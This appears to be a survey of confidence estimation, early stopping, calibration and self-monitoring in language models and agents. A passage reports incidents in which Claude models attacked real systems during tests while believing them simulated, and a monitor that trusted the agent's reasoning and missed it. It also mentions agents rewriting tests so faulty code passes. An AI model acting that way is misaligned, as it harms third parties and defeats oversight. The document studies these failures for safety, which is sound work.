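Token confidence is the negative average of the candidate tokens' log probabilities. When the model is sure of the next token, one candidate has nearly all the probability and the others have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers, so token confidence is high. With three candidates, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a token confidence of 3.1, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1. Token confidence measures only how sure the model is of its next token, and a model can be sure of every token in a wrong argument.

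DeepConf averages token confidence over a 2,048-token window that slides along the trace, and scores the trace by its lowest average. One stretch of low confidence therefore lowers a trace's score even if confidence is high elsewhere. DeepConf can discard the lowest-scoring traces before the vote. It can also stop traces early. It first runs a few traces to the end to set a threshold, then stops any later trace whose window average falls below that threshold. Fu and colleagues reported gains for large models on competition mathematics.

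*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, October 2026) tested the method on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 traces for each of 500 problems from MATH500 and GSM8K. Mallappa then measured how well different scores separated right from wrong traces for the same problem.

| Score used to rank the traces | AUROC on MATH500 | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window average | 0.585 | 0.625 |
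| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's score with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring shorter traces worked better than DeepConf on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line predicting DeepConf's score from the logarithm of trace length and subtracted the prediction from the score, which left a remainder that did no better than chance.

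The score depends on length because a longer trace has more opportunities to reach a low point. If each window independently has a 5% chance of falling below some level, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for a trace with two windows and 40% for a trace with ten.

This effect survives averaging over 2,048 tokens because token confidence drifts slowly, so a window can fall entirely within a low stretch. If confidence varied independently from one token to the next, the ups and downs would cancel and the effect would nearly disappear. Mallappa checked this explanation within single traces from MATH500. As the part examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the score fell by 0.74, compared with only 0.15 after shuffling the tokens, which keeps the same values but removes the slow drifts.

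A brief drop in token confidence is also weak evidence that a trace is failing. On MATH500, confidence fell sharply at words such as "Wait", where the model reconsiders its work, and recovered over about 50 tokens. The drop looked the same in correct and incorrect traces, though incorrect traces contained slightly more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens, compared with 5.8).

Mallappa also simulated early stopping, using four complete traces per problem to set the threshold for the other 12. On MATH500, with half the compute needed to run all 16 traces, the best stopping rule reached 88.4% accuracy, while sampling fewer traces and letting them all finish reached 90.0%. On GSM8K the methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other. Cutting every trace off at a fixed length did much worse than either method because it removed long traces that would have reached the right answer.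 Length is therefore useful for comparing finished traces but is a poor stopping rule by itself.

DeepConf may still work where Fu and colleagues used it, with larger models and harder problems, which produce longer traces. In these tests, 44% of the completed traces on MATH500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than a single window, which reduces DeepConf's score to a plain average. MATH500 also left almost no room for better selection, because the majority vote was right on 92.0% of problems and at least one trace was right on 92.5%.

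A model may write more because it is confused, so controlling for length may also remove some of the confusion signal. But length is easy to measure, so a confidence score is worth computing only if it adds information that length doesn't provide.

### Stopping when an intermediate answer is good enough

A controller can also interrupt the model and prompt it for a final answer. CoDE-Stop, a method from *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026), does this at natural breaks in the trace, such as a blank line or the word "Wait". The controller takes the average probability of the answer's tokens as the model's confidence, c. This suits a stopping rule better than DeepConf's score because it concerns the answer rather than the wording of the reasoning.

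CoDE-Stop ends the trace if confidence is high enough. The required level starts at about 0.9 and rises over the first two breaks. An earlier method, DEER, also stops when confidence passes a threshold, but it has no way to end a trace whose confidence stays below that threshold. Such traces can use a lot of compute. When the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 worked on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, its correct traces averaged 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000.

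CoDE-Stop therefore has a second rule for detecting a trace that is going nowhere. It flags a break as unstable when

2 × current c − previous c < 0.55

The left-hand side is the projected confidence at the next break if confidence keeps changing by the same amount. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.65, the projection is 0.50, so the controller flags the break even though 0.65 is above the limit. If confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.50, the projection is 0.60, so the controller leaves the model alone. Low but rising confidence may just mean that the model is still exploring.

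The controller adds up the flags and stops when the total passes a limit. Each flag has a weight:

weight = log(current position / position of the flag) + 1

When the controller raises a flag at token 1,000, the flag has a weight of 1, which grows to about 3.1 by token 8,000. Early flags count for more because early readings are more informative. Hosseini and colleagues found that confidence rises late in a trace even when the answer is wrong.

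In tests on mathematics and science problems with four open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, CoDE-Stop used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than letting the models reason to the end. It also offered a better trade-off between accuracy and token use than the other stopping methods tested. CoDE-Stop kept its advantage when the count included the tokens used to force intermediate answers from the models.

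Much of the savings here also depends on trace length. The total weight grows as a trace gets longer, because there are more breaks to flag and because the old flags gain weight. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights to add up to one, the savings nearly disappeared. They also added a rule to DEER that ended every trace after 40 steps, which removed some of the waste. CoDE-Stop shortened failed traces further at the same accuracy, so in these experiments confidence helped beyond the effect of length alone. Mallappa's results don't contradict this, because they concern a different kind of confidence and a smaller model.

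The savings may be harder to reproduce in ordinary use. Hosseini and colleagues adjusted the limit on flags for each set of problems according to how long the model usually reasoned about them. A public chatbot receives all kinds of questions mixed together, so its operator would first have to estimate how much reasoning each one normally needs.

DeepConf and CoDE-Stop also need access to token probabilities and the ability to interrupt the model. OpenAI doesn't show users its models' reasoning tokens, so an outside programmer could not apply either method to those models.

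### The metacognitive harness

In May 2026, Cao and colleagues published a retry loop that needs only the text a model returns. They call it a metacognitive harness, where a harness is the program around a model that controls what the model sees and does next. The model rates itself before and after solving a problem. A fitted classifier then accepts the answer or triggers a retry, and a final call picks among the attempts.

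The model is told to give the first rating without calculating anything, so the rating is an impression of how familiar the problem looks. The model also gives a short reason, for example that it recognises the type of problem or finds the notation unfamiliar.

The model has to explain its second rating too, with a specific reason that ties the rating to the attempt it describes. A model that gives only a number may give the same one, such as 0.8, every time.

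The classifier is a support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of points. Each point is an attempt, plotted by its first and second ratings. The classifier estimates the probability that the answer is right from the point's position, and in the tests of the harness's parts the loop stopped when this probability reached 0.7. Cao and colleagues fit a separate classifier for each model because the same rating can mean different things from different models.

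On a retry, the model is told to try a different method and address the doubts it raised earlier. The reasons it gave for the ratings therefore serve as feedback, which an ordinary repeated attempt would not have.

A fresh copy of the model makes the final choice. It receives the attempts' reasoning and answers in random order, without the ratings, and must pick one by number. When Cao and colleagues let the model write a combined answer instead, it tended to solve the problem again and often produced an answer that none of the attempts had reached.

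With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain over a single attempt was 12 percentage points on expert-level science questions, 10 on programming and 5 on visual reasoning. The gain was largest on hard programming problems, where accuracy rose from 55.0% to 74.6%. Accuracy on easy ones fell slightly, from 95.4% to 94.7%.

The table compares the harness with other ways of using more computation. In self-refinement, the model criticises its first solution and revises it if it seems wrong. In budget forcing, when the model is about to finish early, a program adds a word such as "Wait" to make it continue. Of the two methods with four attempts, one uses a separate scoring model to pick the final answer, and the other uses a language model that reads all four traces.

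| Method | Accuracy | At least one attempt right | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | – | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-refinement | 52.4% | 56.6% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Budget forcing | 51.5% | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, scoring model picks | 49.8% | 60.5% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model reads all | 53.7% | 60.5% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
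| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 62.2% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness found a right answer more often than four independent attempts did, although it made fewer attempts. This accounts for about half of its 3.2-point lead over the best method with four attempts. The rest came from giving a wrong final answer less often when it had already produced a right one. It still did so on about one in twelve of those problems.

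Self-refinement gained 4.1 points for an extra $0.16 a question without using numerical ratings. The harness gained another 4.5 points for a further $0.33. Someone with a small budget might do better with self-refinement, the simpler method.

The 100-problem test of the harness's parts was too small to establish how much each one contributed to accuracy. Accuracy fell from 47% to 40% when the harness gave the model its full earlier reasoning on a retry, which is consistent with the idea that old reasoning leads the model to repeat its mistakes but could also be chance. The test gives clearer evidence that the ratings were informative. When the harness accepted a first attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% for a program that stopped at random and about two thirds for versions of the harness that used only one of the two ratings.

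### Choosing a problem and choosing an attempt

The ratings helped determine which problems the harness retried, but Cao and colleagues hid them from the copy of the model that makes the final choice, because the ratings hardly varied between attempts at the same problem. A rating seems to depend mostly on how hard the problem looks to the model, which stays the same across attempts.

Suppose a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one of ten right on a hard problem. It rates every attempt at the easy problem 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. These ratings are perfectly calibrated, and their AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. They show that the hard problem needs more work. But the AUROC within each problem is 0.5, so the ratings cannot help the harness find the one right attempt at the hard problem.

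A signal can therefore have a high AUROC and still be useless for choosing between attempts. Cao and colleagues' figure of 0.74 for Claude's second rating comes from one attempt at each of 100 problems, so it never compares two attempts at the same problem. DeepConf has to make that comparison when it decides which traces to keep, so Mallappa measured its AUROC within problems. Comparing the two methods by their published AUROC would be unfair to DeepConf.

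A model may also be bad at judging between its own attempts. If it misunderstands a concept, it will probably make the same mistake when solving a problem and when rating the answer. Cao and colleagues suggest that ratings reflect surface features of a solution, such as its length and fluency, more than its correctness. A copy of the model that reads the reasoning afresh can at least look for a step that does not follow, though it may share the misunderstanding.

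The harness depends on a model whose ratings are informative enough. Of the nine models that Cao and colleagues examined, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all their standards for discrimination and calibration, and they ran the full loop on that model alone. Most of the others ranked their answers reasonably well, though their ratings were badly calibrated, which the fitted classifier largely corrected. But the ratings that Google's Gemma 4 gave before solving were little better than chance at predicting which problems it would get right, with an AUROC of 0.53.

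## When agents ask, check, replan or stop

An agent that acts in the world has more options than a model that only reasons. When its confidence falls, it can look something up, ask its user, change its plan or stop. Its mistakes can also be more serious, because further thinking can't undo an action such as sending an email.

### Violated expectations as a trigger

In 2005 Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis argued that AI systems are brittle because they don't notice when something has gone wrong. They proposed the metacognitive loop, in which the agent keeps explicit expectations about what its actions will do. When an expectation fails, the agent notes the anomaly, assesses its likely cause, and puts a response in place.

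Suppose a delivery robot drives forward 50 centimetres and predicts that its position will change by 45 to 55 centimetres, but its position stays the same. The loop lets the robot detect the failure and compare its sensors instead of repeating the command, possibly until its battery runs out. If the wheels are turning but the camera image has not shifted, the motors work and the position reading is right, so the robot is probably slipping or stuck.

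The robot then chooses a response. Suppose repeating the command takes 1 second and works 10% of the time, backing up and trying another angle takes 10 seconds and works in half of the remaining cases, and a person takes 300 seconds to arrive. Trying these in order takes 145 seconds on average, less than half as long as calling a person immediately. The robot checks its expectation again after each response, so a failed remedy also provides evidence about the cause.

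In goal-driven autonomy, a surprise can change an agent's goal as well as its plan. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha described this approach in 2010 for an agent in a naval simulation. When the agent detects that the observed state differs from the one it expected, it generates an explanation, forms a new goal if the explanation warrants one, and decides which goal to pursue first. A robot that concludes it is slipping on spilled oil might postpone its delivery to warn people about the spill.

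Both designs detect only violations of the agent's existing expectations. If the robot has no expectation about its parcel, it won't notice that the parcel has fallen off. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a systematic review, reports that most such systems reason about their own thinking with methods much like those they use on the task. This makes them easier to build, but the monitor may miss the same problems as the system it monitors.

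Agents built on language models often lack even this loop. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined agents on 100 research tasks and concludes that they can carry out each step of a project but do not monitor what they have produced, judge whether it is valid, and replan when it isn't. The study attributes failures at every stage of research to this one deficit. This explanation is an interpretation of how the failures group together, and researchers would need to add the loop to see how many failures it prevents.

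### Looking it up, asking or declining

What an agent should do when its confidence is low depends on the cause. If it lacks a fact, a search may help. If the request is ambiguous, only the user can settle what it means, and if the task is beyond the agent's abilities, it should decline. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that try to diagnose the source of the uncertainty before choosing among these responses. Other systems draft an answer first and call a tool only if confidence in the draft is low, which avoids unnecessary searches.

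An agent that decides to ask must also choose a question. One method is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain. If eight explanations are equally likely, a question that splits them four and four yields 1 bit, while a question that separates one from the other seven yields 0.54 bits on average. But information is useful only if it could change the agent's action. If those seven explanations require the same repair and the eighth requires a different one, the second question may be better.

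Whether an agent should act or ask depends on the costs. Suppose it has to pay "J. Smith" and the user has two contacts with that name. Paying the wrong one costs $100. Searching past invoices costs $0.10 and halves the risk of a wrong payment. Asking the user takes $2 of their time and removes the risk. Declining the task costs $20. The table shows the expected cost of each option.

| Confidence in the recipient | Pay now | Search, then pay | Ask | Decline | Cheapest |
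|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | $0.05 | $0.13 | $2 | $20 | Pay now |
| 99% | $1.00 | $0.60 | $2 | $20 | Search |
| 90% | $10.00 | $5.10 | $2 | $20 | Ask |
| 50% | $50.00 | $25.10 | $2 | $20 | Ask, or decline if nobody can answer |

A false alarm, or unnecessary question, costs $2 and a miss costs $100, so asking is better than paying at once whenever the risk exceeds 2%. Just above that level, about 49 in 50 questions will be unnecessary, and a user who receives many of them may start approving payments without reading. An overconfident agent asks too rarely. If it is 99% confident when it should be 90%, it will search instead of asking, and the expected cost will rise from $2 to $5.10.

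The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the wrong payment would cost $10,000, asking is better than paying immediately whenever the risk exceeds 0.02%. Zhang and colleagues call fixed thresholds simple but brittle, and say that training agents to recognise the limits of their own knowledge is more robust but more resource-intensive. They also point out that most methods cover whether to call a tool but not what to do if the tool returns something false. In groups of agents, one agent can treat another's guess as fact.

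### Unanswerable questions

Some questions have no good answer, and a reliable agent should decline them or ask for what is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Further training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

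Models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning traces and then gave firm answers. For example, a model asked when a train will arrive might write that the question doesn't give the distance, assume 200 kilometres, and answer "2:30 pm" without mentioning the assumption. In such a case, monitoring has detected the missing information but hasn't made the answer less firm. A likely reason is that training on problems with known solutions rewards guesses and never rewards declining to answer.

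Those were models from 2025 and earlier. In Cacioli's 2026 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to withdraw its wrong answers, which is evidence of better control. But the questions had answers, and a model that is good at withdrawing its mistakes can still fail to recognise an unanswerable question.

### Replanning when a partner changes course

A partner who switches tasks can catch an agent unprepared. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) built an agent that replans when this happens. They tested it in versions of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen.

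The agent keeps a probability for each skill its partner might be carrying out, such as chopping or washing up. When the partner acts, the agent computes how probable the partner's recent actions would be if the skill it currently thinks most likely were the right one. It treats a probability below a threshold as a contradiction. If the agent is in the middle of a skill of its own, it then interrupts that skill, provided its estimate had been stable and confident and it has not replanned very recently. A language model chooses the agent's new skill.

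For example, suppose the agent puts a 90% probability on its partner chopping and 10% on washing up. The partner walks to the sink, which someone chopping would do 5% of the time and someone washing up 80% of the time. Because 5% is below the agent's threshold of 10%, the walk counts as a contradiction. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of washing up to 64%. The agent has to run its test before this update, because afterwards it believes its partner is probably washing up, and a walk to the sink fits that belief.

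The test multiplies the probabilities of all the actions in a recent window, so the product is more likely to fall below the threshold when the window is longer, even if the partner does nothing odd. Five ordinary actions with a probability of 70% each have a joint probability of only 17%. A cap on the window's length and the other conditions for replanning limit these false alarms.

The table compares the agent with ProAgent, an earlier planner based on a language model. The last two columns show how often an agent that was right about its partner's skill still chose or continued an unsuitable skill itself.

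| Kitchen | Right about partner, new agent | Right about partner, ProAgent | Unsuitable action, new agent | Unsuitable action, ProAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 79% | 78% | 20% | 41% |
| Ring | 71% | 71% | 28% | 38% |
| Forced Coordination | 61% | 60% | 42% | 47% |

The two agents understood their partners about equally well, so the improvement came from acting on what they knew. This is supported by a further test, in which agents that used the belief only to trigger replanning earned more reward in seven of nine settings than agents that only described it to the language model. But rewards varied a lot between games, and in one setting an agent that used the belief for neither purpose had the highest average.

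Replanning more often would be a simpler remedy, but it took far more planning to earn similar rewards. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the agent replanned twice per game and scored 1,533. Replanning every ten steps scored 1,490 with 43 replans, and letting a second language model decide when to replan scored 1,480 with 119. In some other settings, the simpler triggers scored higher. Better timing also cannot make up for a planner that picks poor actions. Agents trained by reinforcement learning on the game beat the new agent in most settings, and the new agent scored close to zero in Forced Coordination, where the cooks depend on each other most.

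Replanning after a surprise is too late if the result can't be undone. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore has an agent criticise its plan before acting on it. The researchers compared successful and failed attempts at the same tasks and found three common faults in plans: not verifying every condition in the task, choosing an ineffective tool, and checking sources too superficially. The agent looks for these faults, revises the plan, and makes a new one later if progress stalls. On GAIA, a set of practical tasks for AI assistants, it solved 58% with GPT-4.1 and 59% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than the other methods tested.

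This check runs whether or not the agent is unsure, so it can catch a mistake made with full confidence. However, it uses tokens on good plans as well as bad ones, and it targets faults that the designers already know about. GAIA consists largely of finding and combining information, so the results provide little evidence about preventing irreversible actions.

### When agents correct themselves

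Interrupting an agent that is about to fix its own mistake is wasteful. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents made 1,403 errors and corrected 725 of them without help. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake one step later, and reopened the airline's page three steps after that.

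Models differed in how often they corrected their errors. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 46%, Kimi K2.5 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 66%. GPT-5 corrected 33%, but it was tested on web tasks with a different program around the model. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, and the slowest took 78. When agents visibly noticed an error and went on to correct it, they usually noticed it after about one step, and the long delays came mostly from finding a fix.

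In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of having noticed the error. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages, learn nothing new, and then buy the right product. A controller that acts only when the agent acknowledges a mistake would miss these cases.

Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they corrected every error, compared with 18% when they corrected only some and 21% when they corrected none. They corrected 76% of later errors that resembled one they had already fixed, and 48% of other later errors. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from the first correction. Another possible explanation is that some kinds of error are easy to fix, so an agent that fixed one would probably have fixed the next anyway.

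They also trained a system to predict, from the last few steps before an error, whether the agent would recover. It identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that would remain uncorrected, depending on the model. They did not test what happens when someone acts on these predictions, and an agent that won't recover alone may not recover with help either. The controller must also account for the harm that waiting could do. Waiting two steps probably does little harm if the agent has opened the wrong page, but it could do a lot if the agent is deleting files.

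### Admitting confusion

Noticing confusion is harder when nobody has explained the task. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games whose rules and goals players have to discover. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud as they played, and compared 144 successful human games with 119 successful games by language models. The models ran inside programs that helped them store observations and test hypotheses.

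| | People (144 games) | Models (119 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Said they did not understand a rule and offered no explanation | 79 times | 29 times |
| Did not know the goal of a level | 57 times | 83 times |
| Of these, had at least one candidate goal | 36 | 79 |
| Accepted a wrong conclusion about a rule | 15 times | 593 times |
| Later corrected it | 11 (73%) | 451 (76%) |

People admitted to having no explanation more than twice as often per game as models did. When models were unsure of the goal, they nearly always had a guess. Of the actions people took to get information, 41% had no particular hypothesis behind them, compared with 11% for models. One player clicked repeatedly without understanding how to move some objects along tracks, then discovered that the arrow keys controlled them.

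Some of these differences may come from how people and models express themselves. People in the study got a reminder to speak after about ten seconds of silence, and someone with nothing to report may well say "I don't understand this". Models write their conclusions in notes and code, which makes wrong ones easier to count. The correction rates are similar, but the human figure rests on only 15 cases. All the games were also successful, so the figures leave out players who held on to a wrong belief and lost.

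### Surprise noticed and explained away

An agent can detect that something is wrong and still find reasons not to respond. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models encountered many signs that their surroundings were real.

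The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the same model, without the preceding context, and the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of the task.

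Suppose an agent starts 99% sure it is in a simulation, then sees three independent signs that are each ten times as likely in the real world. By Bayes' rule, its probability of being in the real world should rise from 1% to 91%. If it assumes each time that a good simulation would look the same, it treats the sign as equally likely either way, and its probability stays at 1%.

Correcting the model's belief that the environment was simulated might not have been enough to stop it. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original record after editing the evidence to show more clearly that the environment was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but acted in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In several places it had reasoned that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. That is a sensible way to check whether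 a step helps with the task, but not whether it is safe. The step does harm only if the environment is real, and even a 9% chance of breaking into a stranger's system is a good reason to stop.

Two other models failed in different ways. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was looking at a complete replica. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the test allowed it to attack. It became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

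Anthropic said in July that the models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When Anthropic later tested one of its automated monitors on the incidents, the monitor also relied on Mythos 5's reasoning, accepted that the environment was simulated, and raised no alarm. A monitor needs evidence beyond the agent's own account, because an agent's mistaken beliefs can mislead anyone who relies on that account.

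In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test cannot show what they would do in a real system.

### Would better self-monitoring make agents safer?

These failures suggest that better self-monitoring could make agents safer as well as more capable. An agent that pauses to check a doubtful step can catch ordinary mistakes as well as steps that conflict with its instructions or values. For example, a programming agent about to rewrite a test so that faulty code passes might detect that its user would object. Self-monitoring could also help an agent that learns over time detect when a new memory or goal would divert it from its original purpose. People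 who use AI for research, including AI safety research, would have fewer persuasive errors to find.

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) describe wisdom as the ability to handle problems that have no calculable best answer. A wise person has many rules of thumb, such as "trust your own judgement" and "defer to experts", and the metacognitive skill to decide which one fits the situation. This skill involves finding missing information, resolving conflicts between strategies, and checking whether the result is plausible. Johnson and colleagues think current AI is particularly weak at this.

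They suggest that designers aim to give AI sound ways of reasoning, because people disagree about which values it should have. For instance, an agent might lean towards inaction whenever an action could be harmful by any of several competing standards. It would then need to know those standards and avoid overconfidence about them. They also propose checkpoints at which a system pauses if its confidence falls below a calibrated threshold, then tries again or seeks outside verification.

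This kind of checkpoint would have helped little in the Mythos 5 case if it had relied on the model's expressed confidence, because the model kept asserting that it was in a simulation. A checkpoint tied to an action, such as the first contact with an unknown outside system, would trigger whether or not the model expressed doubt.

Training the skill is also difficult. Johnson and colleagues note that developers usually reward a model's output, which may be right for the wrong reasons. They suggest rewarding a model only when both its stated strategy and its answer are correct. But a model can state a sensible strategy without following it, so this might make it better at describing good judgement than at using it.

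A more basic objection is that self-monitoring serves whatever goals an agent has. It would also help an agent with harmful goals make fewer mistakes, and might help it hide those goals. Better self-monitoring would also speed up AI progress, leaving less time to solve other safety problems. Johnson and colleagues hope that wisdom brings good aims, and cite evidence that people who reason wisely care more about the common good. But this correlation was found in people, who share a long social history that AI systems lack.

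They concede that building wise AI would add risk if the alternative were to halt AI progress, but think it clearly better than continuing to increase capabilities without wisdom. This argument is reasonable for improvements that mainly reduce errors, but weaker for those that mainly help agents finish longer tasks. Their other reassurance is that AI will remain a collaborative tool in the medium term, with people close at hand, but in the incidents Anthropic assessed, the models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

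## How reliable language models' self-monitoring is

An agent can stop to check its work at the right moment only if its confidence falls when it is wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early and fairly hopeful study of this. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the models they tested gave well-calibrated scores on many kinds of multiple-choice question. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

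### Do models know whether they are right?

The table shows how well different signals have since separated right answers from wrong ones. It does not rank the signals, because the models and questions differ between rows.

| Signal | Models | Task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Trivia | 0.76 to 0.85 |
| Agreement among samples (semantic entropy) | Open models from 2023 | Factual and other questions | 0.79 on average |
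| Probe, before any output | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.88 |
| Stated confidence before trying | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open mathematical conjectures | 0.71 |
| Stated confidence after answering | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | Mixed reasoning problems | About 0.74 |

The trivia figures come from Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026). Gemma 2 was the most accurate of the four models but had the least informative token probabilities. The most informative probabilities came from the least accurate model, a version of Llama 3 without instruction training. On a second set of questions, accuracy was unrelated to how informative the probabilities were. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a more accurate model is not necessarily better at monitoring itself.

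Any measurement of confidence depends on marking the answers correctly. Cacioli had to correct an earlier version of these results. The marking program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, often because the models put the right answer inside a longer sentence. The earlier version had reported that less accurate models always had more informative confidence, but this pattern largely disappeared after the correction.

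Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B would write correct code, using the model's activations after it had read a programming task but before it wrote anything. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based only on the length of the task description. Removing the linear effect of length lowered it only to 0.84. The probe may still have learned which tasks are hard for any model, which an outsider could judge by reading the task.

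*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared a probe on a model's activations with a simple classifier that read the question and the first 48 tokens of the answer. The model passes its input through the same layers several times, and the comparison covered answers that had not stated a conclusion by the end of those 48 tokens. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the classifier. The activations therefore held information that this classifier missed, although the probe did not beat every method of reading the text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

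Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect from commercial models. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 of them. The questions covered spatial puzzles, calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts the model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They scored the models' confidence with a standard measure:

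Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

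Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. These scores don't necessarily mean poor calibration, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21. Flash-Lite's score does prove poor calibration, because it is worse than 0.25, the score for always stating 50%.

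Calibration also varies among strong models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on proof exercises. Other models were most overconfident when they were surest. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. A controller that rechecked only answers rated below 90% would therefore recheck almost none of this model's answers. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely and was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test.

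The hardest test so far used research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures about the geometry of curved spaces that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Removing those that were already settled or badly stated left 87. The model's average stated chance was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%.

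The model's ratings were still somewhat useful for choosing which conjectures to try first. It settled four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. But with only nine successes, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The design also exaggerates overconfidence, because the problems were chosen for their high estimates, and many of those estimates will be too high by chance. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 62% and 10%. Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full proof.

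### Separating monitoring from skill

Comparing two models by AUROC can be unfair because a model that is better at a task also has better evidence about which of its answers are right. Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′.

Suppose a model has to decide whether sentences are positive or negative in tone. Signal detection theory represents the model's evidence about each sentence as a number, which tends to be higher for positive sentences but also varies at random. The model answers "positive" when the number is above some dividing line. The measure of task skill, d′, is the distance between the average for positive sentences and the average for negative ones, in standard deviations:

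d′ = z(share of positive sentences called positive) − z(share of negative sentences called positive)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A model that is right 84% of the time on both kinds of sentence has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2. One that is right 69% of the time on both has a d′ of 1.

An ideal observer bases its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the dividing line, because the answer is more likely to be right when that distance is larger. A model's meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, which shows how much of the available evidence the ratings use.

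| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% |
| d′ | 1 | 2 |
| AUROC of an ideal observer with this d′ | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| AUROC of the model's ratings | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Meta-d′ | 1 | 1 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 0.5 |

The two models monitor themselves equally well as measured by AUROC. But the M-ratio shows that Model A uses all its evidence when it rates its confidence, while Model B leaves much of its evidence unused.

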